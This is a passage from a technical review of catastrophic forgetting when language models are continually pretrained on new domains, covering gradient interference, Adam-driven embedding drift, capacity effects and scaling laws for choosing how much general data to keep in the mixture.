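Outside the domain, the models lost 8, 24 and 28 points, and much of that loss had occurred by the second epoch. Llama 1B ended up no better than guessing on two benchmarks, falling from 40 to 24 on MMLU, which has four options per question, and from 59 to 27 on SocialIQA, which has three. An alternative method, which penalised the model for departing from its original predictions, kept all three models within 3 points of their starting scores outside the domain but improved recall by only 1 or 2 points.

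So the falling loss on the new text didn't reveal the damage elsewhere. But Mousavi and colleagues didn't measure loss on general text, which may well have risen. Their result is a reason not to rely on the target domain's loss, but it doesn't show whether measuring loss separately on the other domains would have revealed the damage.

Some of the lost points may also come from the answer format rather than lost skill. The models had learned to follow instructions before these runs trained them on plain articles with no replay. In the test, they were instructed to reply with a single letter, and the scoring program took the first A, B, C or D in the response. A model that had gone back to writing prose could lose points on questions it was able to answer. The two Llama models were also trained with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) ten times that of OLMo, which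 may be why they lost more.

### A clinical study that found no forgetting

A study of German medicine was more reassuring. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026) is a different paper from the Québec French study with the same main title. The researchers continued the pretraining of eight instruction-tuned Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, on a single pass through 9.5 billion tokens of German medical web pages. They saved 18 checkpoints per model and merged each checkpoint with the original model, by interpolating between their parameters, to preserve the ability to follow instructions.

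They tracked medical knowledge with German multiple-choice questions. For the quality of written answers, GPT-5-mini compared each checkpoint's responses to 216 medical prompts with those of the original model. They then fitted a curve that levels off to each series of scores:

$$y(x) = y_0 + (A - y_0)\left(1 - e^{-x/\tau}\right)$$

Here *x* is the number of training tokens, *y*₀ is the starting score, *A* is the level the curve approaches, and τ sets how quickly it approaches that level. A model reaches 90% of its total gain after τ × ln 10 tokens, or about 2.3τ.

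Answer quality reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and knowledge after 3.5 billion. Only six models had a knowledge curve clean enough to use. Quality levelled off sooner in five of them (p = 0.06), which is suggestive but not conclusive.

Separate ratings of the same answers suggest why. Helpfulness, clarity and engagement stopped improving early, while factual accuracy kept rising to the end, most visibly in the larger Qwen2.5 models. A model that stops training after 2 billion tokens may therefore sound like a clinician but be less accurate than it would be with more training. On 180 HealthBench conversations, graded against physicians' criteria, only two of the eight models finished above their starting scores.

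To check for forgetting, Doll and colleagues ran German versions of MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and the easy and challenging ARC questions. In all eight models, the average score after merging matched or beat the original, and they concluded there was no catastrophic forgetting. (The printed average for one original model is 41.76, but its five scores average 50.2. The merged model still beats the corrected figure.) The GSM8K scores before merging look much worse.

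| Model | Original | After training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 4.32 | 0.08 | 3.94 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 31.61 | 24.72 | 32.68 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.50 | 40.71 | 45.49 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47.99 | 62.77 | 65.66 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 9.40 | 5.08 | 18.20 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 34.65 | 32.30 | 47.54 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71.19 | 57.92 | 72.18 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.77 | 71.95 | 76.19 |

Training lowered the GSM8K score in seven of the eight models, by 13 points in Qwen3 4B, and merging then reversed most or all of the drop. Qwen3 8B still finished 2.6 points lower on GSM8K, a drop of only about 1.6 standard errors, while its five-test average rose from 66.11 to 67.13. The finding of no forgetting therefore applies to training and merging together. Doll and colleagues describe no replay, and merging seems to have limited forgetting as replay does in other runs.

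Other parts of the design also made forgetting less likely or harder to detect. The training data were ordinary web pages, probably similar to much of what Qwen had already learned from, and the models saw them only once. The training text and the general tests were both in German, so better German could have offset losses in other skills. Qwen3 8B gained 2 to 3 points on both ARC tests and on HellaSwag even before merging, but nobody tested whether its English got worse. Four of the five tests used multiple-choice questions about knowledge and common sense, and none covered code or long documents, where some of the largest losses appeared in the midtraining experiments.

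### A score of zero without lost knowledge

The 15-point rise in Qwen2.5 7B's GSM8K score after training on medical web pages suggests that the benchmark measures more than mathematics. The developers of Olmo 3 found a more striking case while preparing their midtraining data. They wanted to know whether their instruction data should include the special tokens that chat systems use to mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends, so they compared short runs on the same data in three formats.

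| Format of the instruction data | GSM8K | CruxEval (reasoning about code) |
|---|---|---|
| No chat format | 49.43 | 32.89 |
| Chat format in ordinary text | 46.02 | 29.65 |
| Chat format with special tokens | 0 | 18.91 |

The special tokens had never appeared in pretraining. After training on them, the model wrote them into its own answers, and the scoring program could no longer read most of them. The model is very unlikely to have lost all its arithmetic, since training on the same conversations in ordinary text lowered its score by only about 3 points. The team left the special tokens out of its midtraining data.

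Sometimes a model stops giving the right answer but still has the knowledge. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. Retraining the model on half of the old task's data brought accuracy back to at least 96%, far above what a model that had lost the knowledge should reach.

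Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, got similar results without retraining on old data. They trained OLMo 2 1B on new facts and tracked older facts that it had recalled correctly. Recall of the old facts collapsed when the model had learned almost none of the new ones. When the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and home cities, recall of the old facts recovered as training continued, then slowly declined. When the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers, it never recovered. Even then, removing a single direction from the change to each weight matrix restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

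This result comes from one small model and one kind of knowledge, but it shows that a single test partway through a run can overstate the permanent damage. Loss has the same weakness, because a fact the model can't currently retrieve would raise the loss on text stating it, just as an erased fact would. A user gets the wrong answer either way, but a developer may be able to recover hidden knowledge much more easily than erased knowledge.

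### What a regression check should contain

Developers should start by measuring loss on held-out text from every domain they care about, including domains missing from the mixture, both on the original model and at several points during the run. This takes little compute and covers material that no benchmark tests. It can't replace benchmarks, even though some mixture methods predict benchmark scores from losses.

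Developers should report each benchmark separately, since an average can hide a large regression, and include at least some in the languages the model already handled well. If they plan to merge models, they should also test the model before merging to see how much damage the merge hides. For a model that scores about 60%, a test needs roughly 4,800 questions for a 2-point drop to equal two standard errors, assuming the two results are independent. Most common benchmarks are smaller, so a small drop on one of them is weak evidence of damage unless it recurs across runs.

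When a benchmark score collapses, researchers should read the model's answers before attributing the drop to forgetting. Measuring the loss on the correct answers is a quick second check, because it doesn't depend on a program extracting the answer from the model's text.

Tests on long documents are just as necessary, because a loss measured on short passages would not show a collapse like Granite-3.3's on long ones. Developers should test at several lengths, up to the longest input the original model could handle.

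## Why does learning one domain make a model worse at another?

A language model stores everything it has learned in one set of parameters, so an update that lowers the loss on mathematics can raise it on web pages. Whether it does depends on how much the two kinds of text push the parameters in the same direction, how long training lasts, and how the training algorithm scales each update. Researchers have tested parts of this account by freezing chosen parameters or slowing their updates. In the largest such study, this removed roughly a third to two thirds of the forgetting. The popular explanation that small models run out of capacity is supported only by comparisons between models that also differ in other ways.

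### One training step, measured on another domain

The gradient of a loss has one number per parameter, giving how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Plain gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance against its gradient. If *g*ₐ is the gradient of the loss on domain A and η is the learning rate, one step on A changes the parameters by −η*g*ₐ.

The step also changes the loss on any other domain B. For a small step, each parameter contributes its own change multiplied by B's gradient for that parameter, and the contributions add up to

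$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \, g_B \cdot g_A = -\eta \sum_j g_{B,j} \, g_{A,j}$$

where *j* runs over the parameters. The sum is the inner product of the two gradients. Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Parameter Learning*, derive this formula and use it to predict which knowledge a model will forget. If B is the same domain as A, the change is −η times the squared length of the gradient, which is never positive, so a small enough step always helps the domain it trains on.

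Suppose a model has two parameters, its gradient on web pages is (1, 2), and η is 0.01. The table shows one training step on mathematics for different mathematics gradients of the same length.

| Gradients | Mathematics gradient | Inner product with (1, 2) | Change in mathematics loss | Change in web loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | −0.05 | −0.04 |
| Orthogonal | (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | −0.05 | 0 |
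| Opposed | (1, −2) | 1 − 4 = −3 | −0.05 | +0.03 |

Mathematics improves equally each time. Aligned gradients produce positive transfer and opposed gradients produce interference.

A run on a mixture steps along the share-weighted sum of the gradients, so with shares *p*ₐ and *p*ᵦ the change in B's loss is

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta \left( p_B \, \lVert g_B \rVert^2 + p_A \, g_B \cdot g_A \right)$$

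The first term is the improvement from B's own tokens, which shrinks as B's share falls. This is dilution. The second term is the effect of A's tokens, which is interference when the inner product is negative. With the opposed gradients in the table, the bracket is 5*p*ᵦ − 3*p*ₐ, so the web loss rises whenever web pages make up less than 37.5% of the tokens. With the orthogonal gradients, any amount of web text lowers the web loss, but more slowly when its share is smaller.

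### Do the gradients of real domains conflict?

Yang and colleagues tested the formula on five open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They gave each model questions from four benchmarks, trained it on the ones it got wrong, and checked which of the others it then forgot. Among the questions whose gradients opposed the training gradient, forgetting was concentrated in the third with the most negative inner products. Qwen2.5 1.5B forgot 48.9% of the MMLU questions in that third (137 questions) and only 1.4% in the least negative third (4 questions). The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on medical questions, where it forgot about as many in the least negative third as in the most negative.

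That is a correlation, but Yang and colleagues also intervened by leaving a parameter unchanged whenever its gradients on the old and new questions had opposite signs. In the opposed example above, this freezes the second parameter, so the web loss falls by 0.01 instead of rising by 0.03, but the mathematics loss falls by only 0.01 instead of 0.05. In the real models, about half to three quarters of the parameters had conflicting gradients. With ordinary training, Qwen2.5 1.5B learned to answer 168 new MMLU questions and lost the ability to answer 188 old ones. With the conflicting parameters frozen, it learned 168 and lost none.

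The zero is less surprising given that the researchers used the old questions themselves to choose which parameters to freeze. The experiment supports the first-order account for short runs on benchmark questions, which differ greatly from pretraining on billions of tokens of raw text.

Conflict seems to be rare in pretraining from scratch. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained a 750-million-parameter model on six English domains and a 1-billion-parameter model on six languages, and tracked the cosine similarity between their gradients (the inner product rescaled to lie between −1 and 1). It stayed mostly positive for the English domains and seldom fell below −0.1 for the languages. An existing method that removes the conflicting part of each gradient did about as well as plain mixing, as expected if there was little conflict to remove.

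This suggests that when a model trains on all its domains together from the start, dilution causes most of the harm. Continued runs may be different, because Li and colleagues found that the similarity started high and decreased during training, and a continued run starts after that decline. Averages over a whole domain can also hide conflicts over individual facts, such as those Yang and colleagues found.

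### Adding code without removing language

*How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* helps to separate interference from dilution because it compares runs in which code replaces language with runs in which code is added to it. The 2024 models were trained from scratch and had 374 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. For each mixture, the researchers trained five models from different random starting points, then fitted a straight line to accuracy against the share of code. That share went up to 90% when code replaced language and up to 50% when it was added.

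The table gives the slope of each line, as the change in accuracy, in points, for every ten percentage points of code.

| Task | Code replaced language | Code added to language |
|---|---|---|
| Turning active sentences into passive ones | −4.2 | −2.6 |
| General knowledge | −0.8 | −1.0 |
| Finding the shared part of several words | −0.9 | −0.5 |
| Reasoning about imaginary situations | −0.5 | −0.6 |
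| Understanding indirect answers | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Translating new sentence structures into logical form | +1.5 | +1.7 |
| Arithmetic with one-digit numbers | +0.6 | +1.7 |
| Arithmetic with five-digit numbers | +1.2 | +4.0 |

General knowledge and reasoning about imaginary situations got worse about equally fast in both settings, so dilution can't be the main cause of those losses. Dilution may explain part of the losses on shared word parts and passive sentences, which were smaller when the language text stayed constant. The paper lists indirect answers among the tasks that code harmed in both settings, but its fitted line for that task rises slightly when code is added. The models were close to guessing on some of these tasks. For example, their general knowledge score started at about 24% on questions with up to six options.

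Arithmetic accuracy improved about three times as fast when code supplemented the language data as when it replaced some of it. With replacement, accuracy peaked at 40 to 50% code and then tended to fall, so even a task that benefits from code needs a fair amount of ordinary text.

Adding code makes a training run longer, so the researchers also trained models on the same total number of tokens, using only language. These models also got worse at passive sentences as the runs got longer, so length explains some of the decline, but code lowered accuracy further. The fitted lines give 64% accuracy for a run that was half code and 82% for an equally long run on language alone.

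Because this experiment changed the training data directly, it's good evidence that code can harm other skills even when no other text is removed, but it doesn't show how. The paper suggests that models exposed to relatively less language lose some of their bias towards linguistic patterns, but it didn't test this.

### What the one-step formula leaves out

The formula treats the loss as a straight slope, but gradients change as the parameters move. *ADEPT* (2025) gives a bound on forgetting that allows for this:

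$$F \le g_B \cdot \Delta + \frac{\beta}{2} \lVert \Delta \rVert^2$$

Here Δ is the total change in the parameters and β is the fastest rate at which B's gradient can change. Suppose the web loss in the two-parameter example has curvature β = 2 in every direction. With orthogonal gradients, one step on mathematics raises the web loss by 0.0005. Ten steps in the same direction raise it by 0.05, a hundred times as much, because the increase is proportional to the square of the distance.

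Curvature matters most for a well-trained model. When a model is at the minimum of its loss on general text, any movement away raises that loss, even though the gradient there is zero and so the first-order formula predicts no harm from any new domain. A model can therefore forget even when its domains' gradients are not opposed.

A real run also takes thousands of steps, and the damage can build up in different ways. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, distinguish collision, in which a few updates conflict strongly with what the model knows, from erosion, in which many weak conflicts add up. They detect likely collisions with a quantity called token energy:

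$$E = 1 - 2\pi_y + \sum_k \pi_k^2$$

where π*ₖ* is the probability the model gave to token *k* and *y* is the token that actually came next. If a model gives a probability of 0.90 to "Paris" and 0.01 to the token that follows, the energy is about 1.79, close to the maximum of 2. If "Paris" does come next, it is about 0.01. Skipping the highest-energy tokens reduced collision in their experiments. Erosion needed a different treatment, because no single update causes much of it.

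The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models train with a version of Adam. This optimiser keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of the gradient (*m̂*) and one of its square (*v̂*, the second-moment estimate), and changes the parameter by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta \, \frac{\hat{m}}{\sqrt{\hat{v}} + \epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant, usually 0.00000001. If a parameter's gradient always has the same sign and size, the two averages nearly cancel, and the parameter moves by almost η at every step however small its gradient is. A parameter with a steady gradient of 0.00000005 moves 83% as far as one with a gradient 200 times larger. Weak but constant pushes, which plain gradient descent would barely register, can therefore move a parameter a long way.

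### Tokens that the new text never uses

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, October 2026) traced much of the forgetting in continued runs to this kind of push. A model predicts the next token by scoring every token in its vocabulary. The score is the inner product of two vectors, one that represents the context and one that belongs to the token, called its output embedding. Each training step raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others.

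When a model trains on Korean text, the tokens for most English words almost never come next, so the gradient at every position pushes their output embeddings slightly towards lower probability, and almost nothing pushes them back. Adam rescales these tiny gradients into steps of nearly full size. When the model reads English again, it assigns too little probability to the words that come next.

Han and colleagues continued pretraining eight models from four families, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on 40 million tokens of Korean without replay. They also trained three of the models on mathematics, code, and English and Korean instruction data. They measured forgetting as the average rise in loss on held-out text from older domains.

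To find where the damage arose, they grouped the parameters into input embeddings, output embeddings and the body of the network, then split each group according to the square root of Adam's second-moment estimate. They froze one group at a time in the models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The table compares the output embeddings that had the smallest estimates with the body parameters that had the largest estimates they tested. It leaves out the smallest model, whose training collapsed at its usual learning rate.

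| Model | Forgetting removed, output embeddings frozen | Change in Korean learning | Forgetting removed, body parameters frozen | Change in Korean learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 410M | 31.4% | +5.2% | 56.3% | −40.7% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 33.7% | +2.0% | 43.8% | −23.8% |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 37.0% | +0.1% | 57.0% | −13.5% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 31.3% | +1.6% | 25.5% | −1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 51.0% | +4.4% | 26.8% | −36.3% |

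Freezing the output embeddings removed a third to a half of the forgetting without impairing learning. Freezing the same number of parameters in the body of the model, starting with those with the smallest estimates, removed only 0.4 to 12.3%, so the number of frozen parameters doesn't explain the effect.

Han and colleagues' conclusion that forgetting and learning happen in different parts of the model is only partly right. In three of the five models, freezing the body parameters with larger estimates removed at least as much forgetting as freezing the output embeddings. The output embeddings stand out because freezing them reduces learning very little, but freezing those body parameters also reduced OLMo 2's learning by just 1%.

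A gentler intervention was to raise ε from 0.00000001 to 0.0001 for only the output embeddings. This shrinks a typical output parameter's step to less than a thousandth of its size, while parameters with large gradient estimates keep most of theirs. The change removed 39 to 68% of the forgetting in the seven stable models. In OLMo 2, the loss on older text rose by 0.69 instead of 1.14. The models generally still learned Korean about as well, but in Pythia 410M the results varied widely between repeated runs, and two of six runs prevented little of the forgetting and learned less Korean.

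These experiments are strong evidence that movement in the output embeddings causes forgetting, but weaker evidence about Adam's role. Freezing the rare tokens' embeddings and updating them only when their tokens appeared worked about as well as raising ε, and so did lowering the embeddings' learning rate. Any method that holds the embeddings still would work. The evidence for Adam's role is its formula and measurements showing that parameters with very different gradients moved similar distances. Han and colleagues didn't repeat the runs with an optimiser that doesn't rescale steps.

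Forgetting also depends on the new text. Han and colleagues measured the share of the older text made up of tokens that appear fewer than 1,000 times in the new data. For Pythia 1.4B, this share was 34% with mathematics, 56% with code and 63% with Korean, and the loss on older text rose by 0.06, 0.08 and 0.51 respectively. The order was the same in the other two models. The Korean runs used a higher learning rate, which exaggerates the increase for Korean. The share did not reliably predict how much different models would forget. Raising ε removed 25 to 68% of the forgetting caused by mathematics and 53 to 73% of that caused by code.

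With English instruction data, which uses most of the ordinary vocabulary, the same change removed only 6 to 15% of the forgetting. In this case, the forgetting came mostly from the body, where the same parameters hold old and new skills. Freezing the body's feed-forward layers removed 28 to 45% of the forgetting but reduced learning by 4 to 15%.

Han and colleagues measured benchmark scores as well as loss, using Pythia 6.9B after training on mathematics with 1% replay. The average over five general tests fell from 65.9 to 62.7 with the usual ε and to 65.4 with a moderately higher one, an 84% smaller drop. Part of that difference comes from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage. With the higher ε, its score rose 4 points above the original model's. On the other four tests, the higher ε reduced the average drop by 55%, from 3.8 points to 1.7.

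Undoing the drift after training did not work. In three of the Korean runs, the embeddings of absent tokens had moved mostly in one shared direction, which accounted for 66 to 81% of their squared movement. A constant one-sided push would produce this pattern. Palit and colleagues had restored old facts by removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix. In these runs, removing part of the shared direction reversed less than 5% of the forgetting, and removing all of it damaged the new learning. The rest of the movement seems to be the model's adjustment to the drift, since removing it instead made forgetting 1.6 to 2.4 times worse.

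### Do small models run out of room?

Another explanation is limited capacity. A small model has fewer parameters to divide among its domains, so new learning is more likely to overwrite old learning. A larger model could use more separate parameters for each domain, which would bring the domains' gradients closer to orthogonal.

Comparisons of finished models fit this. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined the code and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5, which Alibaba made by continuing to pretrain its general models. Forgetting was low to moderate, larger models forgot less, and the mathematics versions forgot significantly more than the code versions. However, the comparison did not isolate the effect of size, and the mathematics and code versions also differ in their training data.

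The effect of model size is hard to isolate in the Korean runs. The loss on older text rose by 0.66 in Pythia 410M, 0.47 in Pythia 1.4B and about 0.10 in Pythia 12B. But every model trained on 40 million tokens, so the smallest saw about 29 times as many tokens per parameter as the largest, and it also used a higher learning rate. Han and colleagues argue that the large models forgot little because they were "underfed". When they extended the runs to 160 million tokens, forgetting rose from 0.24 to 0.31 in the 6.9B model and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12B model. In both models, most of the increase came by 80 million tokens and the loss then levelled off, so size may still have a real effect. Larger models also tolerate a higher share of domain data, as the capacity explanation would predict.

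If models do fill up, a heavily pretrained one should learn less from the same amount of new text. Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found that it does, in more than 450 runs with models of up to a billion parameters. They pretrained models on web pages for different lengths of time and then continued on code or mathematics. The loss on the new domain followed

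$$L = A \, D_1^{-\alpha_1} \, D_2^{-(\alpha_2 - \alpha_3 \ln D_1)} + E$$

where *D*₁ is the number of tokens in the first stage, *D*₂ is the number in the second, and the other symbols are fitted constants. A longer first stage gives the model a better start. It also shrinks the exponent on *D*₂, so each additional token of code or mathematics helps less. Without the shrinking exponent, the formula's typical error was a third larger on code and about 80% larger on mathematics.

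A heavily pretrained model is still usually the better choice. The formula implies that a lightly pretrained one would eventually overtake it, but Liew and Kato found no clear sign of this crossover in very long runs. Those runs enlarged the model between stages and kept training on web pages, so they are only indirect evidence about code and mathematics.

The reason for the slowdown is uncertain. Liew and Kato found that models with more pretraining had larger gradients when they continued on code, and they suggest that these models are in a steeper region of the loss, where further progress is harder. This is only a correlation, since they didn't change the gradients to see whether learning recovered. Neither the size of the parameters nor the fluctuation in the training loss showed a clear trend. The models may have run out of capacity, or become less able to learn for some other reason.

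They also measured loss only on the new domain, so their results don't show that heavily pretrained models forget more. The slowdown still makes the trade-off worse, because a developer who starts from a heavily pretrained model must train on more code to get the same improvement, which leaves fewer tokens for other text.

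## How much general data must stay in the mixture?

The amount depends on how much performance on general text a developer is willing to give up. In 2024, two research groups published formulas for choosing the mixture ratio. Gu and colleagues found that about 52% to 70% of tokens should be general data when the new domain is finance. *D-CPT Law* (Que, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives a chemistry example in which 7.6% was enough. Most of the gap seems to come from the groups' different rules for how large a drop in general performance was acceptable.

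Both formulas are scaling laws. The researchers trained many small models, fitted curves to the losses, and used the curves to predict the losses of runs they hadn't done. Both formulas cover only the simplest case, a mixture of general data and one new domain.

### The critical mixture ratio

Gu and colleagues call a mixture ratio, the share of new-domain data, feasible if the loss on the new domain falls during continued pretraining and the general loss ends no more than 0.05 above its starting value. The general loss must also have levelled off or begun to come down by the end of the run. The critical mixture ratio is the highest feasible ratio. A run below it could have used more new-domain data and still kept the general loss within these limits.

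They combine the two losses into one quantity:

$$F = L_{\text{dom}} + \lambda \, (L_{\text{gen}} - L_{\text{gen},0} - 0.05)$$

Here *L*dom is the loss on the new domain, *L*gen the general loss, *L*gen,0 the general loss before the run, and λ the weight on general loss. A ratio passes if *F* starts to fall before the run ends. Gu and colleagues used weights between 100 and 7,000. With weights that large, *F* can fall only once the general loss has almost stopped rising, so in practice a ratio passes if the general loss has peaked by the end of the run.

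To avoid training at every possible ratio, they fitted power laws. At the end of a run, either loss depends on the ratio *R* as

$$L(R) = \alpha R^{s} + \beta$$

and at a fixed ratio, the changes in the two losses over *T* training tokens follow

$$\Delta L_{\text{dom}} = \alpha_1 T^{s_1} + \beta_1, \qquad \Delta L_{\text{gen}} = \alpha_2 T^{s_2} + \alpha_3 T^{s_3} + \beta_2$$

The α, β and *s* symbols are fitted constants. The general loss needs two power terms because it often rises and then falls, which one term can't do. Finding the peak of that curve at several ratios shows how high the ratio can go for a given run length, and Gu and colleagues fitted another power law to this relationship. For their smallest model it is roughly

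$$R^* = 0.225 \, T^{0.269} - 0.481$$

with *T* counted in units of 200 million tokens. A run of 20 billion tokens has *T* = 100, which gives a ratio of about 30%.

The experiments used four models trained from scratch on 200 billion tokens of Chinese, English and code. Each model then trained for another 20 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, one tenth of the peak rate in pretraining. The new domain was finance, including news, regulations and company announcements, and it made up between one eighth and all of the data in this second stage. A further experiment, on the smallest model, used academic papers as the new domain.

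| Model size | New domain | Critical mixture ratio | General data that must remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 460 million | Finance | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| 940 million | Finance | 34.9% | 65.1% |
| 1.6 billion | Finance | 41.4% | 58.6% |
| 3.1 billion | Finance | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 460 million | Academic papers | 36.7% | 63.3% |

Academic papers made up about 10% of the original pretraining data, and finance made up less. Gu and colleagues conclude that a model tolerates a higher share of a domain that resembles its earlier training data. That is plausible, but the evidence is a single comparison at one model size.

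### How much harm does the 30% limit prevent?

The table shows how each share of finance data changed the smallest model's loss after 20 billion tokens, and when its general loss peaked. These values are calculated from the fitted constants.

| Finance share | Fall in finance loss | Rise in general loss | General loss peaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.32 | 0.004 | after 8 billion tokens |
| 25% | 0.36 | 0.008 | after 16 billion tokens |
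| 33.3% | 0.38 | 0.011 | not within the run |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.017 | not within the run |
| 75% | 0.44 | 0.032 | not within the run |
| 100% | 0.46 | 0.149 | not within the run |

When finance data made up an eighth of the tokens, the model got about 70% of the improvement in finance. The loss on general text rose slowly until the last 25% of general data was replaced with finance data. That replacement raised the general loss by another 0.117, more than three times the increase from all the earlier replacements, and lowered the finance loss by only 0.02.

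The tolerance of 0.05 barely affects the published ratios, because every share up to 75% stays within it. Gu and colleagues report a rise of under 0.02 for all of those shares, though their fitted curve gives 0.032 at 75%. The 29.8% comes from the requirement that the general loss has peaked. At a one-third share, the fitted curve peaks after about 23 billion tokens, so that share narrowly fails in a 20-billion-token run but would pass in a 25-billion-token run.

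The peak is also very flat. At a 25% share, the general loss peaks about 0.0078 above its starting value and falls by less than 0.0001 by the end of the run. The 25% share passes and the one-third share fails, but their final general losses differ by only about 0.003, so a developer comparing the two models on general text would be unlikely to notice a difference.

Oddly, the rule allows a lower share of finance in a short run than in the full run, even though the short run raises the general loss less. With a third of the tokens from finance, a run of 5 billion tokens would raise the general loss by about 0.008, compared with 0.011 for the full run. The rule is stricter for the short run because it stops well before the peak.

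The acceptable share of finance data also depends on the weight λ. If a unit of general loss counted ten times as much as a unit of finance loss, instead of at least a hundred times, the weighting would still strongly favor general ability, but a 50% share of finance data would pass in the smallest model.

The critical mixture ratio is only the highest share of new text at which the general loss has stopped rising by the end of a particular run. The loss may still be higher than when the run began, as it is even at a 25% share.

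### Do larger models tolerate more domain data?

The critical ratio rises steadily with model size. Gu and colleagues explain this by saying that models with more parameters have more room for new knowledge. The losses only partly support this explanation. Training on finance data alone raised the general loss by 0.149, 0.105 and 0.077 in the three smaller models, in order of size. Training on an equal mix of finance and general data raised it by 0.017, 0.013, 0.010 and 0.019 in the four models, so the largest model had the biggest increase.

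The largest model has the highest critical ratio because its general loss peaks earlier. Its fitted curves also begin with a jump of about 0.01 at every share of finance data below 100%. Because the jump hardly depends on the amount of finance data, it probably has another cause, perhaps the learning rate at which training restarted. A run on general data alone would have shown how much of the rise came from restarting, but every run included at least 12.5% finance data.

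In *Learning Dynamics in Continual Pre-Training for Large Language Models*, Wang, Tissue and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining models of 106 million, 594 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a new dataset. They measured how far the general loss moved from where more general data would have taken it, and found that this shift followed nearly the same curve at all three sizes. They suggest that if this held for much larger models, those models' general performance would be more vulnerable, because the same shift would be added to a lower loss.

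The two studies used different data, so it's hard to say which is right, and neither tested models close to the size of those that companies now continue pretraining. A developer can't safely assume that a 70-billion-parameter model can take a higher share of domain data.

### The D-CPT law

Que and colleagues fitted one formula for the loss and left the developer to decide how much harm is acceptable:

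$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B \, r^{\eta}}{D^{\beta}} + \frac{C}{(r + \epsilon)^{\gamma}}$$

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens in the continued run. The other letters except *r* are constants, fitted separately for general loss and domain loss. In the formula for general loss, *r* is the share of general data in the mixture, and in the formula for domain loss, it is the share of domain data.

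*E* is the loss that remains however large the model or long the training run, and *A*/*N*^α is the part that shrinks as the model grows. The next term, which contains *D*, shrinks as the run gets longer. It increases with *r*, so extra tokens help a kind of text more when it has a bigger share of the mixture. The last term penalizes a small share, and the constant ε, usually around 0.1, keeps the penalty finite when the share is zero.

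Que and colleagues chose a formula that reduces to the Chinchilla scaling law, the standard formula for how loss depends on model size and training tokens, when *r* is fixed. They also wanted the loss to fall whenever *r* rises. The term with *D* grows with *r*, so they constrained *C* to be large enough for the penalty to outweigh that growth.

The penalty helps to explain why the best mixture under this law can contain so little general data. With invented constants of *C* = 0.1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, cutting the general share from 100% to 50% adds 0.03 to the penalty, cutting it from 50% to 10% adds 0.09, and removing the last 10% adds another 0.09. The first tokens of general data help far more than later ones, as they did in the finance runs.

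Que and colleagues fitted the law to released models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family, with 0.5, 1.8 and 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining each model for up to 26 billion tokens on general data mixed with code, mathematics, law, chemistry, music or medicine, at nine ratios from 0 to 100% domain data. The main experiments took about 150,000 hours of computing on A100 processors, so few developers would repeat them for their own model.

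The chosen formula fit best overall of the five candidates, accounting for 99.7% of the variation in general loss and 98.0% of the variation in domain loss, averaged over the six domains. The simplest candidate, in which the loss depends mainly on how many tokens of the relevant kind the model has seen, fit worst. When fitted to seven of the nine ratios and used to predict the other two, the chosen formula still accounted for 99.6% and 97.2% of the variation in general and domain loss, respectively. It also closely predicted the general loss of a 7-billion-parameter model, larger than any in the fit, with 20% general data.

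These percentages may overstate how well the law describes the effect of the mixture ratio. Loss varies a lot with model size and run length, so a formula that captures those effects will explain much of the variation even if it is slightly wrong about the mixture. Testing one predicted ratio directly is more informative.

### The chemistry example

Que and colleagues ran such a test with the 1.8-billion-parameter model. They planned to continue it for 10 billion tokens on a mixture of chemistry and general data, and to accept a rise of at most 3% in the general loss. The general loss started at 2.8602, so it could go no higher than

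$$2.8602 \times 1.03 = 2.9460$$

Under the law, raising the share of chemistry always lowers chemistry loss and raises general loss. The best ratio is therefore the one at which general loss just reaches the limit. Solving the general-loss formula for that point gives 92.4% chemistry, which leaves 7.6%, or 760 million tokens, for general data.

They then trained the model at that ratio and at several nearby ones.

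| At 92.4% chemistry | Predicted loss | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|
| General data | 2.9458 | 2.9445 |
| Chemistry | 1.7284 | 1.7291 |

Higher shares of chemistry data pushed the general loss over the limit, as the law predicted. Once the law existed, getting this result took much less compute than a blind search would have.

But an accurate prediction doesn't make a 3% rise in general loss acceptable. The limit allows a rise of 0.086, about 1.7 times the 0.05 tolerated in the finance runs. The measured rise of 0.084 means the typical probability the model gives the right token in general text fell by about 8%. Some midtrained models lost 5 points on individual benchmarks while their average stayed flat, and nobody has checked whether a rise of 0.084 does similar damage.

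The recommended ratio is also close to where the law stops working. Que and colleagues found that when general data makes up 5% of the mixture or less, the general loss rises as the run gets longer. The law can't describe this because it assumes that more tokens always lower the loss. When the general share is above 10%, the loss falls as expected. In all six domains, the change from rising to falling loss happened at a general share between 0 and 10%.

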